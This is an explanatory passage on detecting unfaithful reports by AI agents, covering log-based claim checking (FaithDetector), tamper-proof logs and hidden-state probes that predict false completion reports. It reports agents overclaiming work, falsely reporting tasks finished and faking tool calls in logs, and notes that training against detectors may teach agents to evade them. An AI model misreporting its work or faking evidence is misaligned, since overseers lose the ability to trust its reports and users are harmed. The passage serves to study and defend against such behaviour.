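Overclaiming by itself isn't evidence that an agent confuses the parties. A researcher could test for that confusion by giving the agent two records and asking it who read which files. In the first record, the parent reads the payment files and the subagent reads the login files, and in the second they swap. If the agent credits itself with the payment files both times, it isn't tracking the roles. If its answers follow the swap but it still claims that someone read a file nobody opened, the false claim has a cause other than confusing the roles.

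### Tying each claim to a log entry

The most direct remedy is to check each claim in a report against the log. Yang, He and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector that does this using GPT-6 Astra. It splits the report into claims, looks for evidence in the records from before the report, and gives a reason for each verdict. In a test with 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was given only a one-line request, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

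This is far better than the judge that credited 66 of 99 claims, though the two tests used different claims. Yang, He and colleagues wrote both the program and the labels they scored it against, so someone else should repeat the test. Some of the program's errors came from being too strict. In one case, an agent claimed that an installation had created a certain file, and the program rejected the claim because the agent hadn't checked afterwards, although the installation normally creates that file.

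The log entry needed to support an agent's claim depends on the claim. "I ran the tests" requires an entry showing the command that ran them, and "the tests pass" also requires their result. "The new version is healthy" requires a check on the new version. A claim about a subagent's work requires an entry from the subagent's own log, not just its message to the parent.

Checking the claims in a report doesn't reveal what the report leaves out. If developers reward agents only for avoiding false claims, a vague report such as "I made some changes" is the safest. Yang, He and colleagues suggest testing graders on three reports of the same work, one exaggerated, one accurate and one too cautious. Graders should give the work the same score each time and give the accurate report the highest score for reporting. The researchers also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents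 to evade it.

The agents must also be unable to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues point out that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. A checker that relied on those entries would have confirmed false claims.

In the deleted-table case, a report that passed such a check might read:

- I chose the table, and the user did not name one (Planner's log, line 12).
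- The Reviewer approved the deletion (Reviewer's log, line 4).
- The Worker deleted the table (database log, line 87).
- I found no record that anyone looked inside it first.

The report is still short, but it names the right party for each act. The last line would also have given the user a reason to check the table that afternoon, before the customer noticed.

### Reading internal signals

Another approach monitors the model's hidden states while it works. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether an agent would falsely report that it had finished a task. The probe combines hidden states from the first step, the last few steps and the moment before the final report. If the predicted risk exceeds 50%, the system interrupts the agent and asks it to check its progress or its report against the evidence.

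On three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with at most 0.84 for AI judges that read the transcripts. The risk was often already high before the agent wrote its report. The rate of false reports in two of the models fell from about 57% to 16% on average with the interruptions.

It is less clear what the probe detects. All of the false reports came from tasks that the researchers had made impossible, for example by removing a file, while the honest reports came from both impossible and normal tasks. A probe that detected only that something had gone wrong would therefore do fairly well. Xu and colleagues could check this by scoring the probe on the impossible tasks alone, where it would have to distinguish false reports from honest ones.

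The interruptions may also account for more of the improvement than the probe does. Simply asking the agent to be honest about failures, instead of urging it not to give up, reduced false reports from 81% to 33% in Qwen3-8B and from 58% to 38% in Gemma3-12B. The main comparisons didn't include an agent that had to check its report every time, without a probe. If that worked as well, users of commercial models could use this method without access to the model's internal activity.
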